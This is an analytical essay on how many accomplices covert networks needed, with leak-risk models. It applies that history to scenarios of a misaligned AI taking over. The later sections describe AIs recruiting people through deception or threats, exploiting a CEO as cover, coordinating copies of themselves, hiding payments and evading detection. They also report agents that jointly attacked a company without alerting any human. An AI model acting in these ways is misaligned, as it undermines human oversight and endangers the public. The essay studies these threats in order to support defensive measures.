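Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit proposed in 2007 that secret networks trade speed against secrecy, because more contact between members makes the work go faster but gives outsiders more to notice. They compared a drug-trafficking network with data on the 9/11 hijackers and argued that a network's purpose determines how it balances the two. Traffickers want quick returns, so they accept more contact and rely more on central figures. Terrorists can wait longer for one carefully planned attack, so they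 can keep their contacts sparse.

Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, point out that almost everyone who claimed evidence for the trade-off in political networks was relying on the same study of the hijackers. They tested the trade-off on the British suffragettes, using records of 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people between 1906 and 1914. As the campaign became more secretive, its network became less dense (fewer of the possible links between members existed) and less centralised, as the theory predicts. But large networks tend to be less dense anyway, as the researchers note, and court records show only the women the police caught.

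Diviák's test covers more cases and is less favourable. He compared eleven profit-driven networks with nine ideological ones. The profit-driven networks were more centralised, as predicted, but members of the ideological networks had more contacts (an average of 5.9, compared with 3.2), and those contacts were more likely to know one another. One explanation is that people under threat seek safety among those who can vouch for each other, even though a close-knit group is easier to detect.

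The production cases look more like Diviák's results than like the original theory. Aum had an ideological aim, but its members lived together and its leaders deliberately involved several people in each crime. Pickard's group worked for money, yet it moved its laboratory between states and hid its communications. This is only an impression, because nobody has mapped the contacts inside these groups in the same way.

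The networks Diviák studied had 17 to 86 members, with averages of 31 for profit-driven groups and 50 for ideological ones. These figures may not show that covert industrial networks normally need tens of accomplices, because the networks were trafficking, vehicle-resale and terrorist groups, not factories. Diviák could also include only networks whose records distinguished communication or cooperation from other ties. The sample may leave out small groups, since network analysts would rarely study a group of five. Oliver notes that researchers disagree about whether secret networks tend to stay small.

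Some of the people in such files may also have been unnecessary to the network. Morselli and Giguere (2006), in *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks*, studied a drug-importing network that police had monitored for two years. Most of the non-traffickers in it had only nominal roles and contributed little to its structure. A count of everyone the police recorded can therefore be well above the number the job required.

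### The networks nobody found

The table includes only networks that outsiders learned about. If large networks are easier to find than small ones, the table will make secret production look more labour-intensive than it is. Suppose a country contains 100 secret groups with five members each and 100 with 50 members each, and police find ten of the small groups and 60 of the large ones. The groups average 27.5 members, but those the police found average nearly 44.

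Drug production offers some evidence that this happens. The Californian LSD producers who evaded the police for decades apparently worked with about as few people as Pickard did, or fewer. There is no comparable evidence about undiscovered nuclear or chemical weapons networks.

The Aum case may make the number of people needed look too high, because the group was clumsy. Its factory leaked, and neighbours complained about the smell. A better-run group might have needed fewer people and also given the police less to find, making it less likely to appear among the known cases. Long-lived networks are also overrepresented, because investigators have more time to notice them, and their lifetime totals are larger because they accumulate former members.

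Larger programmes are easier to catch, but this bias affects the figures for the state programmes less. Outsiders spotted South Africa's programme early, but its staff figures come mainly from the government's later disclosures and a survey of former employees. Inspectors could count Iraq's workers because Iraq lost a war.

Court records also distort the count. Baker and Faulkner found that people who were central to a conspiracy's communication network were more likely to be found guilty. A count based on convictions will therefore favour people who talked to many others and may miss someone who did one essential job and spoke to nobody else. This makes known networks look smaller than they were, which partly offsets the tendency for small networks to go unnoticed.

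The sample is also biased toward famous cases. The Toluca laboratory and Pickard's group are well documented because officials credited each with a large share of a national drug supply. Four people who tried and failed to make fentanyl would not have prompted a White House statement. The two cases show that a few skilled people can sometimes make large quantities of a drug in secret, but a typical group of that size probably achieves less.

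## How the risk of exposure grows with the number who know

Judging exposure from a headcount requires an estimate of how much risk each extra accomplice adds. Grimes (2016) proposed a formula for this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, to argue that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would involve too many people to stay secret for long. With the same parameter values, the formula predicts almost perfect secrecy for a group the size of Khan's network, which is hard to believe.

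### Grimes's formula

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each of them reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. exp is the exponential function.

If each of N people independently keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of leaks, and the rest of the formula gives the chance of at least one leak in t years. He assumes that a single leak ends the conspiracy and that outsiders never discover anything on their own. For small groups the yearly rate is almost exactly N times p, so doubling the number of people has almost the same effect as doubling the time.

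Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance in 2013. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed in 1998 that the FBI's forensic laboratory had been using unsound methods. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke, and solved for p. The last column of the table applies each estimate to 40 people over ten years.

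| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Fitted p per year | Chance of exposure for 40 people in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 | 0.16% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 | 0.17% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 9.3% |

Grimes used the lowest value, about four in a million. Even so, a moon-landing hoax that involved all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 would have a 95 percent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. A vaccine cover-up by the 22,000 staff of two public health bodies would take nearly 35 years to reach the same chance of exposure. A conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members if it were to keep the risk below 5 percent for ten years.

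### Forty people for ten years

Suppose 40 people know a secret and it has a 50% chance of coming out within ten years. If L is 0.5, then 10 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰) must equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The chance that somebody talks in a given year is therefore 0.0693, and the chance that all 40 keep quiet that year is 0.9307. The fortieth root of 0.9307 is about 0.9982, so p, each person's chance of talking in a given year, is about 0.0018.

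Each person would need roughly a 1 in 560 chance of revealing the secret each year. That doesn't seem high for people who might get arrested, fall out with a partner or boast to a friend, but it is about 440 times Grimes's value. With his value, the 40 people would need more than 4,000 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure.

The one in two chance is only an assumption, since nobody knows how often groups of 40 get caught. But Pickard's LSD group shows how badly Grimes's value can fit a small network. It had about six people and lasted about five years before one of them went to the authorities. The formula gives such a leak a chance of about 1 in 8,000. Fitting p to this case as Grimes did gives 0.025. A single case is a poor basis for a general rate, particularly when the case is known because somebody talked, but Grimes's three cases have the same weaknesses.

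Much of the gap comes from how he counted the people who knew. In his method, p is roughly 0.69/(N × t), so counting ten times too many people makes p ten times too small. He counted every employee of the National Security Agency, although he thought far fewer knew about PRISM. For Tuskegee, he used the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, although the study mainly involved one small division.

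Grimes deliberately chose a low p, which favours the conspirators, so that his case against giant conspiracies would be stronger if they collapsed anyway. But an analyst who mistakes this minimum for a realistic estimate will conclude that small networks hardly ever leak. The estimate of p also depends heavily on who is counted. In the FBI case, Grimes used 500 forensic staff, but only 28 analysts were directly involved in the discredited hair comparisons. Using 28 gives a p of 0.0044, more than twice what the 40-person example requires.

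The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, who exposed many of the historical networks through intercepted cargo, satellite photographs or chemical traces. One could add a term h for the yearly rate at which outsiders find the network:

L = 1 − exp(−t(h + 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

If Grimes's p were right for the 40 people, the outside risk, h, would have to account for more than 99 percent of the total risk of exposure. h depends on factors such as the number of shipments, the size of the buildings and how hard a rival government is looking. Adding an accomplice may barely change h, while adding a workshop full of unwitting workers could raise it considerably.

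Informants can involve both the risk that an insider talks and the risk that outsiders detect the network. An insider may talk only because an intelligence agency found him and put pressure on him. A leak probability p estimated from people like Snowden, who came forward on their own, is weak evidence of how a middleman facing prison would behave.

### Corrections and objections

Grimes originally also modelled conspiracies whose members die or leave. In one example that started with 5,000 people, the chance of exposure rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the chance can't fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes had multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate at the end of the period, when few conspirators were left.

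In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced this calculation with one that adds up the changing rate over time. The corrected probability of exposure for shrinking groups is higher than his original estimate. The correction does not affect the 40-person example or the formula for a constant N, on which he based his main conclusions.

The formula also uses the chance of a leak within a year as if it were a rate, which matters only for very large groups. Because a chance cannot exceed 1, the model needs at least three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, however many people know. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes applied nearly the same p week by week. A conspiracy of about 887,000 drug company employees then reached 95 percent in 45 weeks, whereas the yearly version would give about three years. For 40 people, the choice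 between weeks and years makes almost no difference.

In the discussion nmrqip started, mjrobbins objected that nobody can derive a general p from three cases when one value is more than 50 times each of the other two. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a reasonable defence of an argument about moon landings, but it doesn't help estimate the risk for a small network.

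The magazine Little Atoms questioned the assumption that the chance of a leak stays constant, since some secrets matter less over time. The risk may fall in some industrial networks once a factory has closed and its equipment is gone, but it may rise in others if staff lose their jobs, as it did when sixteen South African weapons workers threatened to sell what they knew.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) discusses two objections by the philosopher David Coady, which also apply to the historical networks. No one can count the conspiracies that were never exposed, and exposure doesn't always mean failure, as South Africa's programme shows. Hagen adds that people often don't believe a leak, so a confession may have no effect.

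The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, and it can be wrong in either direction if they don't. Suppose the 40 people, each with the p of 0.0018, belong to eight groups of five close friends, and the members of each group either all talk or all stay silent. That leaves eight independent decisions a year instead of 40, and the chance of exposure in ten years falls from 50 percent to about 13 percent. Aum's leaders may have made their members' decisions less independent by involving several people in each murder.

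An organiser normally starts with the people he trusts most. If the fortieth recruit is more likely to talk than the fifth, the risk of exposure grows faster than the headcount. The arrest of one member may also lead others to confess, but this mostly affects how much the authorities learn, since they already know something by then.

### Who blows the whistle

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. They researched each case using interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Most took place in the United States.

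At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to act at least partly for moral reasons. Many also had other motives. At least a third bore a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial incentive. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's. They also cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

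Only four of the 30 whistleblowers, or 13 percent, sought anonymity, and two of those four were later identified. Beri and Baker think this probably understates how often whistleblowers in general seek anonymity, because anonymous cases are less likely to become famous. Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases where the facts were unclear. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and at least four people received death threats.

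These figures can't be used to estimate p because they cover only people who spoke up and eventually got a hearing, not those who knew and said nothing. At least 90 percent of these whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least two-thirds first reported it within a year of finding out. Only 20 to 33 percent had been complicit themselves.

Most of them are therefore more like an unwitting worker who discovers the truth than an accomplice who agreed to join. An unwitting worker has no secret to reveal until he suspects something, although he could still help an investigator by describing a part or naming a customer. Once he suspects, he may be more willing to talk than an accomplice, because he has no crime to confess.

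The risk from unwitting workers depends on how many there are, how often they work out what is going on, and how often they report it. Suppose a network has 280 of them, close to the estimate for Khan's Libyan order. If one in 1,000 works it out each year, and one in ten of those tells the authorities, the yearly rate of exposure is 0.028, about what 16 accomplices would add at a p of 0.0018. Both fractions are invented, but the example shows that unwitting workers could matter even if each is very unlikely to discover the truth.

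People who discover wrongdoing do not always report it. The whistleblowers had to overcome fear of retaliation in at least 43 percent of cases, and doubts that anyone would act in at least 40 percent. Geiges had much the same worries when he kept working for Khan's network. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their own organisation. In a covert network, a worker who did this might alert the organiser before any outsider heard.

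### How outsiders found secret nuclear sites

Governments have looked for hidden nuclear programmes for decades, so their record gives some idea of how well outsiders can detect one without a whistleblower. Baker (2023) reviewed this record up to early 2023 in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that seven countries had pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired a weapon as a member, although North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal.

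IAEA inspectors were good at guarding material they knew about. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the agency's standard inspection agreements. But those agreements, which date from the early 1970s, did little to help inspectors find undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while bound by these agreements, and inspections alone revealed none of them. Iraq came close to making a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

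According to Baker, this weakness arose partly because the negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and to a large extent the agencies did. He lists four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given it special powers after the war.

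After the Iraqi failure, many countries accepted stronger agreements, known as Additional Protocols, which give inspectors wider access at short notice. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while under one. The agreements may have deterred such attempts, but they have not been tested much. The one known exception to their clean record is Iran, where inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear activity at three sites.

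This evidence supports including a term like h in the formula, but it doesn't separate outside detection from leaks. Intelligence agencies use satellites and monitor trade, but they also recruit spies, and Baker found little public information about which method led to which discovery.

He also gives a reason to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. A government that wants its weapons to deter enemies or bring prestige has to let others know about them, and a new leader may disclose what an old one hid. This partly answers Coady's first objection for states, but not for drug laboratories or private suppliers, who gain nothing by announcing what they did.

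### Hiding against detection

The chance of being found also depends on technology, which may change faster than the number of people involved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) modelled a race between technologies for hiding nuclear programmes and technologies for finding them. Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs and to pass on tacit knowledge, but also to help analysts search satellite images and trade records.

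The model gives each side a score. The hiders' score, P, starts at 20 and grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score, D, starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

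The chance of detection never falls below 10 percent, however large the hiders' advantage. Allison and Herzog assume that states begin secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years.

The model was run with three speeds of growth in hiding technology, with initial doubling times of about three years, 25 months and seven months. One variant adds a large early investment in detection. In another, more states make attempts once the hiders have a big lead, which can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

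| Growth in hiding technology | Basic model | With better detection | With opportunistic states | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Medium | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk if hiding technology improves slowly, but makes little difference if it improves quickly. Allison and Herzog conclude that, if it improves quickly, governments would have to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

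Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast, and several of its results follow closely from its assumptions. At the starting scores, the formula gives a detection chance of more than 99.99 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the secret plants that inspectors missed. They based the 0.4 in the formula on the IAEA's target of about 90 percent for detecting diverted material, but guarding a known stockpile is easier than finding a hidden factory. They also say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fast case, but by their formula it would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6 percent.

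The model does not include the number of people who know. If AI did the work of half a programme's engineers, fewer people could reveal the programme, but this would appear in the model only as an unspecified increase in the hiders' score. Grimes's formula, by contrast, includes the number of people but not detection technology.

The model assumes that states make 0.05 attempts a year, or 0.5 per decade on average, so the 0.40 undetected attempts in the basic fast case are already close to the maximum it allows. Allison and Herzog support this rate partly by counting the secret programmes that came to light after 1991, so the true rate is higher if others stayed hidden.

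## Whether the historical numbers bound what a misaligned AI would need

The human organisers in the historical cases had bodies, bank accounts and old friends, but they had to find specialists for whatever they could not do themselves. A misaligned AI would start without the friends but might have much of the expertise. Whether the historical counts set bounds on how many accomplices it would need depends on how much these differences matter to the job.

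### What the scenarios assume about human helpers

Published scenarios rarely give a number of human accomplices. In Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, the AIs need people mainly to own or rent things for them, such as property and servers. He suggests they might recruit these people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. In the version where humans have kept AI scarce, a single system starts with "a few human allies". Karnofsky argues only that such an attack could succeed and does not address why AIs would attempt one.

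Michael Vermeer, who led a study of AI extinction risk at RAND, an American research institute, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and could not rule out the last two. They concluded that an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and a way to keep operating without people afterwards. Vermeer does not estimate how many people it would have to persuade. According to The Sociable, the team judged in its May 2025 report that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

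In other scenarios, a person controls AI that is loyal to them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems might need no human supporters. This assumes AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

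In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of a fictional company has his AI make its successors secretly loyal to him. AI already does most of the company's research, so few employees could notice. He needs a few of them to grant him access, which he tells them is for an investigation into insider threats. The plot therefore requires one accomplice, the CEO himself, and a handful of unwitting workers. Members of the project guess that the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator is 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

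The CEO's low number of accomplices does not carry over to an AI acting for itself. He has a legal identity, authority over his staff and a plausible reason to ask for access. A misaligned AI would have to rely on someone else for these, possibly the CEO himself. The AI Futures Project notes that a CEO using a loyal AI would look basically the same from the outside as a CEO whom an AI was exploiting and would later turn on. In the second case, he would be organising his own coup while unknowingly helping the AI take over.

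None of these scenarios describes a system in use today. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

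### Testing the counts as a maximum and a minimum

The Toluca laboratory's four or five people were apparently enough to make kilograms of fentanyl, so the task does not require 50. But the case does not show that five helpers would be enough for an AI that lacked something those people depended on, such as a trained chemist or dealers who already had customers, even if the AI had other advantages.

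The count of 15 to 20 named accomplices in Khan's foreign sales is a worse guide to how many would be enough, because they had a state laboratory's surplus to sell and still never delivered a working plant. Among the private operations, only the two drug laboratories and van Anraat's chemical trade clearly delivered what they set out to, and each did one fairly narrow job.

Using a count as a minimum is harder to justify. Even if South Africa could not have run its enrichment plant with fewer than the 250 people it employed, which is plausible because the plant needed staff on every shift, that would be a minimum for people using the equipment of the time. A minimum comes from a list of jobs and a judgement about which ones one person can combine. Both depend on what the organiser can do without help, so a different organiser may need a different number of people to make the same product.

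In the example of the illegal casino, the owner ordered cabinets from a metal workshop under a false description, and he and the workshop's owner were the two accomplices. If an AI had placed the order, the workshop would have done the same work, but there would have been only one human accomplice, or none if the workshop's owner had not noticed the coin tray. However, the casino's owner could pay in cash and inspect the cabinets himself, and an AI would have needed somebody to do those things. The historical number could therefore be too high or too low for an AI, and more detail about the original case would not settle which.

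The list of jobs in a historical case is more useful than the total number of accomplices. An analyst can ask of each job whether an AI could do it or would have to give it to a person, and whether that person would have to know the purpose. The answers will be uncertain, but they will apply to an AI organiser rather than a human one.

### Testing them as a guide to exposure

An AI that needed fewer accomplices would not necessarily keep its secret longer. In the leak model from the previous section, 40 people who each have a 0.18 percent chance of talking in a given year face even odds of exposure within ten years. An AI that needed only ten people would face the same odds if it had to recruit strangers who were four times as likely to talk. At the 2.5 percent annual rate fitted to Pickard's LSD group, even three people would have about a one in two chance of exposure in that time.

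Speed could help a misaligned AI more. Forethought expects AI from a single project could eventually do more of the thinking behind military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If the original 40 people had to keep quiet for only one year, their chance of exposure would fall from 50 percent to about 7 percent. But this lower chance applies to a whole project only if the physical work speeds up too. South Africa needed years of trial and error to get its enrichment process working, and faster thinking would not have shortened every test.

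Adding an accomplice can also lower the risk, which the leak model does not allow for. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project suggests that a small group might be more likely to seize power than one person, partly because there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. A head of security who joins the plot will not investigate it, just as a bribed police commander will not raid a drug laboratory. In the same footnote, the project gives the opposite argument, that powerful AI might make human allies largely unnecessary. It points out that many dictators seem to have taken power more or less alone, using "pawns" who knew little of the plan.

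The historical headcount doesn't show how long an AI's work would take, who its accomplices would be or what positions they would hold, so an exposure estimate for an AI needs separate information on each.

### Expertise and brokerage

An AI could most easily replace the people who worked mainly by talking and writing, such as van Anraat and Tahir. An AI that could also plan the work and give technical advice might take over the jobs of several people in Khan's network, all of whom had to know something about its purpose.

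But a broker also brings a reputation. Khan's middlemen ran real companies, and many had done business with his suppliers for years. An unknown customer should face more questions, although SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, asked none. How much this would hinder an AI therefore depends on how careful suppliers are, and their historical record is poor.

Practical skill, which Aum's factory lacked, is harder to replace. An AI might know far more chemistry than Aum's leaders did and still misjudge a leaking valve it had never handled. Cotra answers that a capable AI could learn by trial and error. That may be right for a company that can fail openly, but in a secret factory each failure uses up materials and time, and may increase the risk of exposure by causing smells like those Aum's neighbours complained about.

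### Copies, robots and strangers

An AI could use copies of itself as accomplices. Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level system could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, over 1,000 times the number of people working at Google or Intel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". It found no agent that tried to alert a human.

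This is good evidence that an AI could get help from other AIs without the friendship, pay or shared religion that human accomplices usually needed. But copies of one model have had the same training, so their decisions about whether to report a plot are unlikely to be independent. If developers managed to train one copy to report it, most of the others would probably do the same. A thousand copies might therefore behave more like one accomplice than a thousand. The owners of the machines they run on can also keep records of what the copies do, whereas police rarely have records of conversations between friends.

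Copies alone cannot do physical work, but they might be able to do it through robots. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 once production grows. It also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. If they do, the historical counts of human workers will no longer be a useful guide. Until then, as Lee argued, robots that need occasional help still need a person nearby.

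For the remaining tasks, an AI would have to recruit strangers, whereas Khan and Asahara could draw on years of trust. Money and fear can partly replace trust, as they do for the cartels, but the cartels have gunmen to punish members who talk. An AI might in time become a person's trusted employer or inspire devotion, but there is no known case of this yet.

### Hired workers and payments

An AI would have less trouble with jobs that need no trust. Online hiring could let it divide work into smaller pieces than Tahir did at SCOPE. RentAHuman cannot yet replace a machine shop, but an AI could order from ordinary companies, as Tahir did. Like him, it might then need a trusted person inside the factory.

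A misaligned AI would also have to pay its workers and suppliers, which leaves records. If it paid in cash, as Iran reportedly did, it would need a person to deliver the money. Electronic payments are easier to trace, but only if someone has a reason to look. Bank records did not stop Iraq's weapons programmes, and a payment for an ordinary machine part would not look unusual whether the customer was a person or an AI.

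### Protection, chips and electricity

Khan's buying and South Africa's weapons programme both continued for years after foreign governments learned of them, because a state protected each one. A misaligned AI would have no state of its own, and its developer could try to shut it down as soon as it was discovered, so it might need to stay hidden throughout.

A misaligned AI could, however, rely on someone else for protection. Karnofsky describes AIs operating from property that officially belongs to human allies, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. The exploited CEO in the AI Futures Project's scenario would provide even better cover, because he could tell his staff to stop asking questions. Officials might also hesitate, as they did with Aum, if the evidence was ambiguous and the company was important to the economy. This protection would last only while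 the protector was deceived or willing to help.

An AI also needs chips and electricity, and the industries that supply them employ the tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate. Vermeer's last requirement, that the AI could carry on without humans, is about this dependence. But an AI that has not yet revealed its aims does not have to replace those people, because a power station's staff will keep the electricity on for a customer whose plans they know nothing about. The AI needs these workers, but they keep no secret for it, so counting them as accomplices would make the count meaningless. Its dependence on them does limit what it could do openly.

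### The size of the job

Some of the scenarios involve far more production than any secret network has managed. Vermeer's team concluded that making the Earth uninhabitable through climate change would take a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but more than 100,000 times the mass of thiodiglycol van Anraat delivered to Iraq. The historical cases provide no basis for estimating how many people it would take to do this in secret, or whether it could be done at all.

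Extinction may be the wrong threshold. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI would only need to take control, after which it could do as it liked at any speed. The reply cites the Netherlands, where it estimates that the deaths of about 0.01 percent of the population were enough to make further resistance seem pointless. The objection is fair, but the number of deaths that makes a country surrender is not the number of helpers the attacker needs, and Germany used an army to invade the Netherlands in 1940.

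Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Even a few battalions probably include more than a thousand soldiers, far more than the number of accomplices in any of the private networks except the cartels. But the soldiers would already be on a government's payroll, so the plotters would not have to recruit or equip them. We can learn something from the historical counts about secretly producing one item that an AI wanted, but not about how many people it would take to seize a country, which may require no secret production.

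### Finding a hidden AI project

A covert network might try to develop AI rather than a physical product. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments that had agreed to ban some kinds of AI research could detect this. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such projects look harder to find than historical weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

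He cites an earlier finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary household owns, but he knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. South Africa, by comparison, could not hide the existence of its enrichment plant.

However, small experiments are not enough to build a leading model, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail at a larger scale. Researchers therefore need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. For now, governments could also watch the researchers. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development at thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort on such research to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and companies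 obey the law.

Automation would weaken both advantages. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs computing power but not human experts, and the AI has no career to lose. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for this reason. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best at finding covert projects. But whistleblowers have to be people who know about the project, or AI systems willing to report it. If automation removes most of the people, whistleblowing becomes less reliable.

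He remains uncertain how easy verification would be overall. His argument also concerns research, which is easier to hide than manufacturing. An AI that wanted physical goods would still need materials, workshops and shipments, and outsiders discovered several of the historical networks through these.

### What threat modellers and defenders can use

Assuming that an AI "recruits some humans" leaves out most of what determines whether the scenario is plausible. A usable threat model would have separate counts of human organisers, other knowing participants, unwitting workers and AI copies. For each person, it would include the job, the reason the AI can't do it, and an estimate of how long the person would have to keep quiet. An analyst whose only support for a number is a historical case should say which conditions differ. For example, "four accomplices, as at Toluca" is misleading if the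 AI has no chemist and no dealers.

Defenders can also raise the number of accomplices a plot needs. The AI Futures Project recommends dividing duties inside AI companies and requiring several people to authorise sensitive access, even for the CEO. A CEO who needs approval from three departments has to deceive or recruit someone in each. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers. These measures would also hinder a misaligned AI working through a CEO, though a persuasive AI might deceive all three departments.

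Outside AI companies, brokers deserve particular attention because one broker can connect a secret customer with many honest suppliers. A rule requiring suppliers to ask who the final user is, and to check the answer, would give them more chances to catch a false story. The rule would work against either a smuggler or an AI, so governments could adopt it without first deciding how likely AI takeover is.

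Banks and hiring platforms can see connections between jobs that compartmentation hides from each worker. A platform can see every job posted from the same account, and a bank may see who pays for several accounts. Even simple screening rules caught most of the suspicious jobs on RentAHuman. Platforms could also require every AI agent to have an identifiable person or company behind it. That would give investigators somewhere to start, although it would not prove that the person understood what the agent was doing.

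Agents already hire people with permission, so hiring alone is not a warning sign. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists "recruiting human assistance" under unauthorised resource acquisition, one of seven indicators that an AI may be escaping control. Three or more indicators in a single case are enough for level 4 on its warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5. An agent that hired someone without permission, lied about the job and hid the arrangement from its operator would probably reach that level. To check, developers would have to compare the agent's messages with its permissions, so they need to keep records of both.

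People who notice something odd also need somewhere to report it. Scher suggests anonymous channels, protection against retaliation, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also points to an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards may matter less to someone like Geiges, who was not sure the deal was illegal. He might have been more willing to ask a confidential adviser whether it was.

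Unwitting workers need an even simpler channel, because they may have only a strange drawing or an unusual customer to report. Hiring platforms could offer this channel on every job page and pass related reports to the same investigator. AI agents could have a similar way to report other agents, if developers train them to use it and a person reads the reports. Whoever receives any of these reports also needs a law that allows them to act. The Japanese police had no such law when they found chemical traces beside Aum's factory.
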